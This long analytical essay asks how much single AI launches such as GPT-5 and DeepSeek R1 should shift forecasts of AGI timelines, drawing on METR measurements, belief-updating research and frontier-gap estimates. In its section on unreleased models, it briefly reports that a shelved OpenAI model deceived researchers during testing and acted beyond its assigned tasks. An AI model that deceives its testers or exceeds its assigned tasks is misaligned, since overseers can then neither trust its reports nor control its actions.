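- Some jobs are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, and METR's tests cannot measure horizons at 99%.
- Most months-long human projects involve working with other people, and none of METR's tasks does.
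- Doubling a horizon doesn't double the amount of work AI can take over, because the remaining failures may be more complicated and take people longer to fix.

The forecast also depends on the shape of the curve. If each doubling comes more easily than the last, horizons grow faster than exponentially. The AI Futures Project's model has a parameter for this, and according to the same note, changing that parameter alone can move the arrival of an automated coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050. One launch gives very little information about how sharply the curve will bend years from now, so a forecaster who is mainly uncertain about this has almost no reason to change the date.

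### A budget for changing one's mind

Priors and noise levels are open to dispute, so a check that needs neither is useful. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) derives one from the fact that a rational forecaster's beliefs should, on average, become more certain as they move. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the forecast probability, p. Uncertainty is p × (1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a forecaster who follows Bayes' rule, expected total movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty, whatever the kind of evidence.

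Their example uses two tosses of a fair coin and a bet on two heads. The probability starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the probability drops to zero and stays there, for a movement of 1/16. If it is heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, for a movement of 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. Each case has a 50% chance, so the average movement is 3/16, equal to the initial uncertainty.

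Someone who gives a 25% chance to AGI within four years should expect the squared changes in their forecast to add up to 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875 over that period. If 30 notable models launch in that time, each launch can account for at most 0.1875 ÷ 30 = 0.00625 on average, and the square root of that is 0.079. A typical move of about eight percentage points per launch would therefore leave no room for the forecast to change in response to any other news.

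Eight points is a high estimate because it assumes that launches are the only source of information and that the question is settled at the end. If half of what the forecaster learns comes from elsewhere, such as research papers, company revenues or months passing without AGI, the typical move falls to between five and six points. The expected movement is smaller still for a more distant date. Someone who gives 25% to AGI by 2045, and expects to be at either 10% or 40% four years from now with equal probability, has an expected movement of only 0.0225. Spread over 30 launches, that gives a typical move of less than three points per launch, even if nothing else moves the forecast.

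A forecaster who went from 25% to 45% after R1 and then down to 20% after GPT-5 would have used 0.04 + 0.0625 = 0.1025, which is more than half the four-year budget.

The budget is an average over all possible outcomes, so a single large move can exceed it and still be justified. Suppose AGI is announced and a forecaster goes from 25% to 100%. The squared change is 0.5625, three times the budget of 0.1875. But a well-calibrated forecaster makes that jump only a quarter of the time. The other three quarters of the time, they drop to zero, a squared change of 0.0625, so the average is still 0.1875. Likewise, Augenblick and Rabin note that a rational forecaster can go from 5% to 100%, but only 5% of the time. Large moves become suspicious when they keep reversing and leave the forecaster no more certain than before.

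The rule also needs a probability for a yes-or-no question. Augenblick and Rabin prove that no such limit exists for someone who reports only the average value they expect of some quantity, because we can't tell whether a swing is large without knowing how widely the outcomes could range. A median AGI year has the same problem. A forecaster who moves it from 2030 to 2036 and back might be overreacting or might have had a very flat distribution. The chance of AGI by the end of 2030 avoids this problem because it always lies between 0% and 100%.

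Augenblick and Rabin examined the forecasts of more than 3,000 people on nearly 300 geopolitical events from 2011 to 2014. On average, beliefs moved about 20% more than the reduction in uncertainty justified. People who moved more than other forecasters on one event also tended to do so on others, so part of the excess seems to be a personal habit.

### How people misjudge weak and strong evidence

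An average excess of 20% could hide larger errors in both directions. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) tested this by varying the strength of the evidence. They told 500 people online that a computer had picked either a green or a purple deck of cards, with equal probability. Participants knew how many diamonds and spades each deck contained. They saw one card and estimated the chance that it came from the green deck, with bonuses for accuracy.

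The decks came in 16 strengths. In the weakest, one deck had 50.5% diamonds and the other 49.5%, so a card was almost no evidence of which deck it came from. In the strongest, the split was about 95 to 5. People moved too far when the correct answer was below 60% and not far enough when it was above two thirds. They treated the very weakest cards as about twice as informative as they were. The switch from moving too far to not moving far enough came at 64%, a Bayes factor of about 1.8.

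The researchers fitted a curve to these answers, taking the strength of a card as the natural logarithm of its Bayes factor:

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

GPT-5's Bayes factor of 1.18 is well inside the range where people overreact. On this curve, a typical participant would treat it as 1.25 and, starting from even odds, move to 56% instead of the correct 54%. From the same starting odds, they would underreact to a Bayes factor of 20, treating it as less than 8 and moving to 88% instead of 95%.

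The overreaction is real but tiny in percentage points, and it can't by itself explain why someone would stop expecting near-term AGI after one launch. The participants knew exactly what was in the decks, an advantage the public did not have in August 2025. After a launch, people have to estimate for themselves how often each hypothesis would produce such a result. Someone who assumes half the true noise will calculate a Bayes factor of almost 2 when it should be 1.18, a far bigger mistake than the one in the experiment.

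People also paid too much for weak evidence. In another part of the experiment, participants could buy up to three cards before guessing. Most bought at least one even when a card could move their forecast only to 52.5% or 55%, which wasn't worth the price. When each card could move it to 73%, buying all three was the best choice, but 81% of participants bought fewer. With practice, participants overreacted less to weak cards, at least over the session's twelve rounds.

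Augenblick and colleagues found the same pattern in markets with more money at stake. They analysed more than five million transactions on a sports betting market and four million daily prices of options on the S&P 500 share index. They could not observe how informative each piece of news was, so they used the time left until the outcome instead. Months before an option expired, the beliefs implied by prices kept moving back and forth while uncertainty hardly fell. In the last two weeks, they moved about the right amount or too little. Prices also reflect traders' attitudes to risk, so this evidence is less direct than the experiment. But the markets overreacted most when the outcome was far off, and questions about AGI are usually years from an answer.

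Older research separates how extreme the evidence looks from how much of it there is. Tversky's *Decision Under Conflict* (1990) reports experiments he ran with the psychologist Dale Griffin. In one, 16 Stanford students knew that a coin, when spun, lands on one side three times out of five, but not which side. They saw 12 sets of results and judged the chance that the coin favoured heads, with $20 for the most accurate student. The correct answer depends only on the number of heads minus the number of tails, and each extra head multiplies the odds that the coin favours heads by 1.5.

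| Spins | Correct answer | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 heads, 0 tails | 77% | 85% |
| 10 heads, 7 tails | 77% | 59.5% |
| 5 heads, 0 tails | 88% | 92.5% |
| 19 heads, 14 tails | 88% | 60% |

Five heads in five spins and 19 heads in 33 are equally strong evidence, yet the students were nearly certain after the first and barely moved by the second. Across all 12 sets, the proportion of heads influenced them about six times as much as the number of spins, when the two should have counted equally. Very few students took part, but in the later card experiment people also gave too little weight to several signals at once.

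A launch that disappoints everyone the same day is like the short run of heads, while a trend through a couple of dozen models, some above the line and some below, is like the 33 spins. If people treat AI news the way these students treated coins, they will overrate the launch and underrate the trend, and the second error is larger in the table.

Another of the experiments tested whether people compare hypotheses at all. Fifty students saw seven heads in 12 spins of a coin that might land on heads 60% of the time. When the alternative was a fair coin, the chance that it was the 60% coin was 54%, and the students' median answer was 55%. When the alternative was a coin that landed on heads 25% of the time, the correct answer rose to 95%, but the median rose only to 65%. The students had mostly judged how well seven heads fitted the 60% coin. Someone who decides that GPT-5 looks like a plateau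 without considering how it would have looked if there were no plateau is making the same mistake.

Tversky and Griffin also gave students prior odds. One group learned that a type of coin had a 90% chance of favouring heads, and then saw five heads and five tails. That result is equally probable whether the coin favours heads or tails, so its Bayes factor is 1. The answer should have stayed at 90%, but the median answer was 60%.

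## Separating the model from the way it was launched

In August 2025, few people based their updates about AGI timelines on METR's estimate of a 137-minute time horizon for GPT-5. Most relied on their own chats with the model, its version number and headlines. OpenAI's choices about names, default settings and publicity affected all three without changing what GPT-5 could do at its best.

### The paired lists for R1 and GPT-5

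About a week after the launch, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* that the same forces had made R1 look better than it was and were now making GPT-5 look worse. He listed these forces for each model, and most items on one list have a counterpart on the other.

| Feature | R1, January 2025 | GPT-5, August 2025 | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | The story of a "six million dollar model" gave a false idea of the cost | People assumed OpenAI had spent far more computing than it had | Factual, and open to checking |
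| First use | A clean app that showed the model's reasoning went viral | Usage limits, missing older models and a broken router | Documented for GPT-5 |
| Style and settings | A new style made it seem better | A new style, and people tested the default version | Mostly opinion |
| Timing | It came at an ideal moment between other releases | Earlier models had already delivered the most impressive gains | Release dates support most of it |
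| Momentum | Stories of a rising China | Stories of a failing OpenAI | Opinion |
| Stock market | Investors panicked out of ignorance | Investors wisely shrugged | Interpretation |
| Name | No counterpart | The "5" raised expectations | An argument others also made |

GPT-5's bad first impression is the best-documented example. Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* also reports the broken router, the usage limits, and changes to the model's personality that users disliked. Altman conceded that OpenAI had "totally screwed up some things". The company soon restored GPT-4o, an older model that many users missed, and the menu for choosing between models.

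GPT-5 was several models, including a fast one, a slower one called GPT-5-Thinking and a Pro version, plus a router, software that automatically chose which model answered a question. When a hard question goes to the fast model, the user gets a worse answer and blames GPT-5. On launch day OpenAI also released two smaller versions, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano. Epoch AI's index scores GPT-5 at 150.0, GPT-5 mini at 145.8 and GPT-5 nano at 140.9. GPT-5 nano's score is slightly below that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in February.

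Release dates support the point about R1's timing. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, but the public could not use it until 16 April 2025. R1 came out in between, so people compared it with the weaker o1. Mowshowitz mentions that Anthropic had launched a model just before GPT-5. That model, Claude Opus 4.1, came out two days earlier, but Epoch scores it below o3, so it can't have made GPT-5 look much less impressive. o3 is the better explanation, because it had already given users much of the improvement since GPT-4.

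Mowshowitz also says DeepSeek skipped safety testing. If so, R1 reached the public sooner after training than an American model would have, and the gap between release dates makes DeepSeek look closer to the frontier than it was.

The items on style and momentum are harder to test, and he treats the stock market inconsistently. He dismisses investors' alarm in January as ignorance but cites their calm in August as a hint that GPT-5 was fine, so he counts the market as evidence only when it supports his view. Price is also a problem for the lists, because a low cost helped make R1 a sensation but did almost nothing for GPT-5's reputation. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist at Princeton, told the *Financial Times* that GPT-5 stood out for being cheap and quick. With this many items to choose from, someone could explain almost any reaction after the fact, so the lists are more useful for deciding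 what to discount than for working out what caused each swing.

### Names, promises and prices

Transformer argues that OpenAI had taught people to expect a much bigger model with each whole number, then gave the number to a refinement, and that o3 would have been a better model to call GPT-5. Epoch's scores show that names follow capability only loosely. GPT-5 scored 2.9 points higher than o3, and the releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 added another 8.6 points over the next eight and a half months.

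The name GPT-5 is still weak evidence that OpenAI had no far stronger model ready to sell in August 2025, because a company that expected to have one within weeks would probably have saved the "5" for it. Altman said OpenAI could have made another giant model but didn't have enough chips to serve everyone who wanted it, so it made one that was cheaper to run. His explanation is evidence about how large a model OpenAI could offer hundreds of millions of users that summer, but it has little bearing on whether making models larger would still improve them.

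Price deserves more weight than the other features when it reflects the real cost of running a model. If the same performance becomes cheaper, people can use the model more, including for AI research. But a company can also cut its price to win customers, and an outsider usually can't tell whether its costs have fallen.

Before GPT-5 launched, the head of ChatGPT told reporters that people would really feel how good the model was. Anyone who shortened their timeline because of such talk should reverse that change when the model falls short, but lengthen the timeline no further. Someone who relied on the trend instead has nothing to reverse. Much of the disappointment in August was about GPT-5 falling short of its publicity, which is better evidence of how reliably OpenAI forecasts than of the pace of AI.

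Quoting only part of a promise can distort it further. Altman's statement that chatbots like ChatGPT were not going to get much better fitted the story of a plateau, but he said in the same remark that AI models were still improving rapidly. Mowshowitz thinks he meant that casual conversation had little room left for improvement, which seems the most natural way to reconcile the two statements.

### Why frequent releases make each step look small

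GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. From February 2024 to June 2026, 17 more models took the lead and held it for a median of about seven weeks. GPT-5 led for 61 days. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes the newer jumps as faster but smaller.

More frequent releases should bring smaller jumps. If the best time horizon doubles every seven months, it roughly triples in 352 days but grows by only 17% in seven weeks. If it doubles every four months, it grows more than sevenfold in 352 days and by 32% in seven weeks. The slow trend seen in a single yearly jump would therefore look far more impressive than the fast trend seen in seven-week steps. A 32% gain is also too small to detect reliably with one METR measurement.

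The count of 17 somewhat exaggerates how often a clearly better model arrived, because Epoch counts a new leader however small its lead. On 7 October, for example, GPT-5 lost the top spot to GPT-5 Pro, a more expensive version of itself, by half a point. Epoch says several models would have stayed on top moderately longer if it had counted only statistically significant changes. It also ranks past models by today's scores, which may differ from what people could have known at the time.

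Comparing models a fixed time apart avoids much of the problem. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 3.4 points higher than the previous leader, which had come out seven weeks earlier, and 14.2 points higher than o3, which had come out a year earlier. Someone who looked only at the latest step would have seen less than a quarter of the year's progress.

People forget how limited older models were, which makes the comparison harder. Mowshowitz quotes Peter Gostev, who was preparing side-by-side tests and struggled to find any interesting task that an early version of GPT-4 could do. People who felt they had waited two years for a minor update were comparing GPT-5 with o3, which had been out for less than four months.

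### When passing the test isn't enough

Benchmarks can also mislead, often by making models look more useful than they are. Five days after GPT-5's launch, METR's *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025) reported a test of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. Each task had taken the projects' own developers between 20 minutes and four hours. The model never saw the automatic tests that would score its code, and METR threw out attempts in which the model had found the human solution online.

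The model's code passed all the tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 points either way. METR's staff then reviewed 15 attempts by hand and found that none could be added to the project without changes. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three broke the project's formatting rules. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four, about a third of the time a human had taken to do the whole task.

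Four passing attempts is a very small sample, and the reviewers did not maintain these projects. The projects also have unusually strict standards, and METR used a basic set-up that might have improved with better instructions. A larger study by METR (2026) addressed some of these problems. Four maintainers of well-known software projects reviewed 296 pieces of code from five AI models, mixed with 47 human solutions that the projects had already accepted, without being told which were which. They approved only 68% of the human solutions, so METR scaled the models' results to allow for picky or inconsistent reviewing. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI code that had passed the automatic tests.

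The study's results for GPT-5 support some of the complaints about it. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 of 95 tasks, Claude Opus 4 on 60 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63. These automatic scores were similar, but METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker than that of Anthropic's models. A programmer who said in August that GPT-5 was less pleasant to work with than its scores suggested may have noticed a real weakness.

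Test scores overstate the level of capability much more clearly than they overstate the trend. The share of code that reviewers would accept rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the share that passed the tests, but METR calls the evidence for this difference weak. When only models that set records at release were included, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year and was not statistically significant. If usefulness lags behind test scores by a constant amount, AGI arrives later than the scores imply, but a new launch is no reason to add that delay again.

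The gap might be widening in other kinds of work. Naam calculates that, at an 80% success rate, time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those OpenAI sees in its own work and 41 times as long as those Google sees. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. His comparison combines different kinds of tasks and estimation methods, so the exact ratios are unreliable.

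### Developers who felt faster

The METR reviewers were judging finished code. A person's sense of how much AI helps them can be much less reliable, as a trial in the first half of 2025 showed. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had an average of five years' experience on their projects. The programmers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do anyway, averaging two hours each, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

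| Change in time per task when AI was allowed | |
|---|---|
| Programmers' forecast beforehand | 24% less |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The 95% interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to other settings, since these programmers knew their large, demanding projects extremely well and had less to gain from AI help. Still, it is striking that the programmers thought AI had sped them up, even though they had just done the work.

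A second trial began in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) found that the returning programmers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new ones took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because some programmers would no longer work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the trial probably missed much of the work that AI helped with most. METR also had trouble timing people who ran several AI agents at once, and had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.

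METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the new data suggest that recent models speed developers up materially. Both intervals are consistent with no effect, so the numbers alone don't establish this. The refusals add some evidence, because programmers who turn down paid work that they would have to do without AI value AI highly. But the first trial shows that programmers can value AI without being faster with it.

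### What casual users can notice

Most people who tried GPT-5 in its first week asked it short, easy questions. Older models already answered these well, so GPT-5 had little room to do better. METR's success curve shows roughly how much of the improvement a casual user misses. The table uses the time horizons METR measured at launch for two models, adds a hypothetical model with a 27-hour horizon, and assumes a steepness of 0.8 for all three.

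| Time the task takes a person | o3 | GPT-5 | Model with a 27-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 97.4% | 98.1% | 99.7% |
| 2 hours | 45% | 53% | 89% |
| 8 hours | 21% | 27% | 73% |

On one-minute tasks, replacing o3 with GPT-5 turns a failure into a success about once in 140 attempts. Someone who asks ten questions a day would see one such improvement about every two weeks, and might not recognise it. On two-hour tasks, the rate is about once in 13 attempts. Even the imaginary model, whose horizon is nearly 12 times as long as GPT-5's, would hardly look different to someone who asks only one-minute questions. METR fitted the curve to technical tasks, so the exact rates don't carry over to ordinary conversation, but people who ask only easy questions will notice little improvement once a model gets almost all of them right.

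Users notice tone, speed and usage limits every time they ask a question. Many of the complaints about GPT-5 were about losing GPT-4o's flattering manner. OpenAI had good reason to change its product in response, but the complaints were almost no evidence about when AGI will arrive. The number of complaints adds little, because ten thousand people complaining about the same broken model router are all reporting one fault.

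### When an impression is worth using

The two kinds of METR study suggest when people's impressions add information that a benchmark lacks. The software maintainers judged qualities that the automatic tests left out, and they knew the standards that real code had to meet. They also compared several models on the same tasks without knowing which model wrote which code. The programmers in the trial, however, were guessing how much time they had saved, which is better measured by timing the work.

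An impression of GPT-5 deserves weight if it comes from someone who used the strongest version on difficult work and can describe a fault that the benchmarks don't measure. It deserves more if that person tried an older model on the same task. It should change a forecast of AGI only if the fault would matter for AGI and the trend data don't already reflect it. A cold personality doesn't meet this standard, but messy code might, because an AI that needs constant correction can't replace many workers.

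One common doubt about AI is whether it can learn from its mistakes over repeated attempts. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduces a benchmark that tests this by having models play a complex board game, *Earthborne Rangers*, repeatedly. Epoch found little sign that they improved with experience. Measuring a weakness this way lets forecasters track it over time instead of rediscovering it at each launch.

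### The models that companies don't release

Even a perfect assessment of a launched model shows only what a company was willing to release. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and two related models in September 2026, and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed on 28 September that it had dropped this plan for safety reasons. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026), people had expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra, especially at tasks done without human help, but it deceived researchers in testing and acted beyond its assigned tasks. Someone who tracked only launches would have seen no progress from this model.

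The gap between released and unreleased models seems to have grown. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said both companies hold models far more powerful than those they sell, and that staff are discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The sources are anonymous, and people alarmed about safety may be more willing to talk to a reporter. But OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it may slow down or hold back even if doing so hurts the company.

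As companies grow more cautious about releasing their strongest models, a shortage of impressive launches becomes weaker evidence that AI has reached a plateau. To illustrate with invented probabilities, suppose that six months without a stronger public model would happen 60% of the time if AI had reached a plateau. If companies released everything they built, such a gap might happen only 10% of the time under rapid progress, so it would favour a plateau by a Bayes factor of 6. If companies often held back their strongest models, the gap might happen 40% of the time under rapid progress, and the factor would fall to 1.5. Faster progress could even lead to fewer launches if models become harder to control as they become more capable.

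The gap between companies' best internal models and their public ones was probably smaller in 2025. OpenAI released o3 117 days after announcing it, and Mowshowitz wrote in August 2025 that companies had better internal models that were expensive and unpolished. He also pointed out that a company with an outstanding coding model might not hurry to sell it, because rivals could use it to catch up. A forecaster judging GPT-5 could reasonably have assumed that the strongest existing model was a few months ahead of the public one. A forecaster who assumed the same in late 2026 would probably underestimate the gap.

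Outsiders can't simply ask for the missing measurements. Anthropic gave METR unusual access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose that the redactions had affected them. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement where checking it would be most useful.

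But some results from unreleased models are public. A mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems. Other mathematicians can check a proof without access to the model that found it. A forecaster can then ask how likely such a proof would be if AI had plateaued, just as they would for a benchmark score.

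## DeepSeek R1 as a worked case

Three claims spread together in January 2025: training a leading AI model had become far cheaper, China had caught up with the United States, and AGI would come sooner as a result. Each claim needs different evidence, and much of it concerns V3, a model DeepSeek had released a month before R1 to far less attention.

### What the $6 million covered

DeepSeek released V3, an ordinary language model, on 26 December 2024, and R1, the reasoning model it built on V3, on 20 January 2025. Both models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them.

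The figure of about $6 million comes from DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and covers only V3. DeepSeek counted the hours its Nvidia H800 chips spent on training and multiplied them by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour.

| Stage of V3's training | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from 14.8 trillion tokens (word fragments) of text | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
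| Learning to handle longer documents | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Final training as an assistant | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek stated in the same report that the total leaves out earlier research and trial runs. It also leaves out the extra training that produced R1. Bank of America called the figure misleading because it omitted research costs, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, although DeepSeek had disclosed this. The misleading part was many people's comparison of one DeepSeek training run with the billions that American companies spend in total.

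Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made this point in his 29 January essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He cited reports that DeepSeek owned about 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, worth around $1 billion. V3's training used 2,048 chips, about 4% of that number. The reports may be wrong, but any company that trains models at this level needs many more chips for experiments than for the final run.

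The $6 million is believable for what it covers. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses standard formulas to estimate that a model of V3's design and size should need about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported.

Nvidia's share price fell by about 17% on 27 January, by which time DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. The usual explanation is that investors expected cheaper training to reduce demand for chips. The timing suggests that they were reacting more to the attention around R1 than to new information about costs, because DeepSeek had published V3's training cost a month earlier and the R1 release added nothing to that information.

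Amodei called the fall in Nvidia's share price baffling, because he thinks a company that finds a cheaper way to train models spends the savings on training better ones. Nvidia's revenue rose from about $130 billion in the year to January 2025 to $215.9 billion the following year. That is evidence against the idea that efficient training would soon shrink the market for chips, though one year of sales can't show what the shares should have been worth in January 2025.

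### Whether the saving was on trend

Amodei argued that V3 cost about as little to train as anyone should have expected. He estimated that the cost of training a model to a fixed level of ability falls about fourfold a year, so a model as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o should cost three to four times less a year later. V3 was weaker than those models, which he estimated would reduce its training cost by another factor of about two. A model like V3 could therefore cost eight times less than the American models and still be on trend.

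He would not give Sonnet's exact cost, but he put it at a few tens of millions of dollars. V3 cost 5.4 times less if Sonnet cost $30 million, and nine times less if Sonnet cost $50 million.

The eightfold figure assumes a full year of progress. Amodei's own dates put the training of Sonnet and V3 only 7 to 10 months apart, which lowers the saving he should have expected:

expected saving = (annual fall in cost)^(months ÷ 12) × (allowance for V3 being weaker)

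| Annual fall in cost | Months apart | Allowance for V3 being weaker | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 12 | 2x | 8x |
| 4x | 7 to 10 | 2x | 4.5x to 6.3x |
| 4x | 7 to 10 | None | 2.2x to 3.2x |
| 1.68x | 7 to 10 | 2x | 2.7x to 3.1x |

The 1.68 in the last row comes from a 2020 estimate by Amodei's former team and covers only better algorithms. Amodei guessed that the rate had since risen to about four, including better chips and more efficient use of them.

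If Sonnet cost $30 million and V3 was half as good in Amodei's sense, V3 was on trend. If Sonnet instead cost $50 million, V3 was three to six months ahead of the trend. If V3 was just as good as a $30 million Sonnet, it was about five to eight months ahead. Amodei's argument therefore depends heavily on his allowance for V3 being weaker, which he supported partly with Anthropic's internal tests.

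Critics of Amodei's essay objected that he had compared V3 with a later Sonnet. Anthropic sold two models called Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one released in June 2024 and a better one in October. Amodei counted the months from the training of the original, but his statement that Sonnet remained well ahead fits the October version better. METR later estimated time horizons of 18 minutes for both V3 and the June Sonnet, and 29 minutes for the October one, so the objection is a good one for those tasks. But METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) also shows that V3 did substantially worse than either Sonnet on RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, so some allowance for weakness is fair. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, V3 roughly matched the October Sonnet. METR suspected that V3 might have memorised the answers, but V3 did just as well when METR reworded the questions,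 and slightly better on 18 unpublished questions.

V3 looks much more surprising when compared with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model released in July 2024. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that V3 performed at least as well after 2.8 million chip-hours of training, while Llama took 30.8 million on better chips. Chip-hours therefore fell elevenfold in five months, whereas a fourfold annual fall would give less than a twofold drop over the same period.

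Most of the difference arises because Llama uses more parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training, for each word it processes. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters, almost eleven times as many as V3, which uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion at a time. This approach is called a mixture of experts. Other companies had already built such models, but DeepSeek pushed the approach further and made it work well. Outsiders knew how long Llama had taken to train but could only guess about Sonnet, so they had more reason to be surprised than Amodei did.

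The price of using the models fell too. METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) puts R1 level with the best models of seven months earlier, at 5 to 28 times lower cost depending on which company hosts it. Under the fourfold yearly trend, the cost would have fallen about 2.2 times over those seven months. Some of the extra saving probably came from lower profit margins, because OpenAI had no competition when it priced its first reasoning model, whereas many companies could host R1 and undercut one another.

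A forecaster who already expected training costs to fall fourfold each year should have moved their cost curve forward by a few months at most. One who had relied on Llama as a guide should have cut their estimate of the cost of training a model like V3 severalfold in December, when V3 came out.

### How far behind Chinese models were

The frontier gap is how many months one country's best models take to match the measured capability of another's. Amodei put it at 7 to 10 months for DeepSeek V3, counting from when the models were trained. Most later estimates count from release dates, which outsiders can check.

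METR supplied the first independent measurements. It estimated R1's time horizon at 27 minutes, compared with 22 minutes for o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024, and 29 minutes for the October Sonnet. By that measure, R1 was three or four months behind them. On RE-Bench, however, it only matched GPT-4o, which was eight months old. METR put the overall gap at seven months. The interval around R1's time horizon was 14 to 51 minutes, too wide to distinguish a four-month gap from a seven-month one.

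The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) began testing Chinese models in 2025. It combines many benchmarks into one score, much as Epoch AI does. CAISI (2026) found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. For time horizons, the table below pairs each Chinese model with the best American model whose score it reached. For the last two rows, it uses the American model that CAISI judged similar.

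| Chinese model | Released | American model it matched | Gap | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 6 months | Time horizon |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | o1-preview, September 2024 | 4 months | Time horizon |
| DeepSeek R1, updated | May 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | 7 months | Time horizon |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 8 months | Time horizon |
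| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 8 months | CAISI's score |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months | CAISI's score |

R1 has the smallest gap in the table. *How far behind are open models?*, which compares open-weight and closed models on 17 benchmarks, also finds that the gap was smallest around R1's release. The public therefore formed its opinion of Chinese AI at an unusually favourable moment. (The time horizon for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, comes from a comment on that post, which quotes METR's figure of 58 minutes.)

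Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Every model that has led Epoch's index over that period was American.

Converting a difference in scores into months adds some uncertainty. For early 2026, Epoch AI found the best open-weight models four months behind the closed ones on average, and eight points lower on its index. At Epoch AI's estimated pace of 14 points a year, gaining eight points would take about seven months. Both figures can be right if the American frontier had just risen unusually fast, but people can make the gap look smaller by quoting the four months or larger by quoting the points.

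The choice of tests matters even more. *How far behind are open models?* estimates a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. The benchmarks DeepSeek chose made V4 Pro look about two months behind, a quarter of the lag CAISI found. V4 Pro scored 97% on one mathematics exam and GPT-5.5 scored 100%, but on PortBench, a private test of translating software between programming languages, they scored 44% and 78%. According to CAISI's combined score, V4 Pro would have about a 7% chance of completing a task that GPT-5.5 completes half the time.

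CAISI's estimate deserves more weight than DeepSeek's because CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and a reasoning benchmark from the independent ARC Prize Foundation produced similar results, with 46% for V4 Pro and 79% for GPT-5.5. However, CAISI is part of the US government, which is competing with China in AI, and outsiders can't inspect PortBench.

How much should the two DeepSeek releases have changed a forecaster's estimate of the gap? Suppose that in early December 2024 they put it at 12 months, with a standard deviation of four. That is a reasonable starting point, because METR wrote that open-weight models had previously been much further behind. The new measurements then suggest about six months. Their noise is also about four months if we use the same error as for GPT-5, 0.6 of a doubling, and a doubling time of seven months. Two equally reliable estimates deserve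 equal weight:

(12 + 6) ÷ 2 = 9 months

The standard deviation falls to 2.8 months. Cutting the estimated gap by three months is a large update, and later measurements suggest that it should have been slightly larger. Yet on these numbers, the chance that the gap was less than a month is below 1% both before and after the update. R1 was strong evidence that China was closer than people had thought, but since the measurements still showed a gap, it was almost no evidence that China had caught up.

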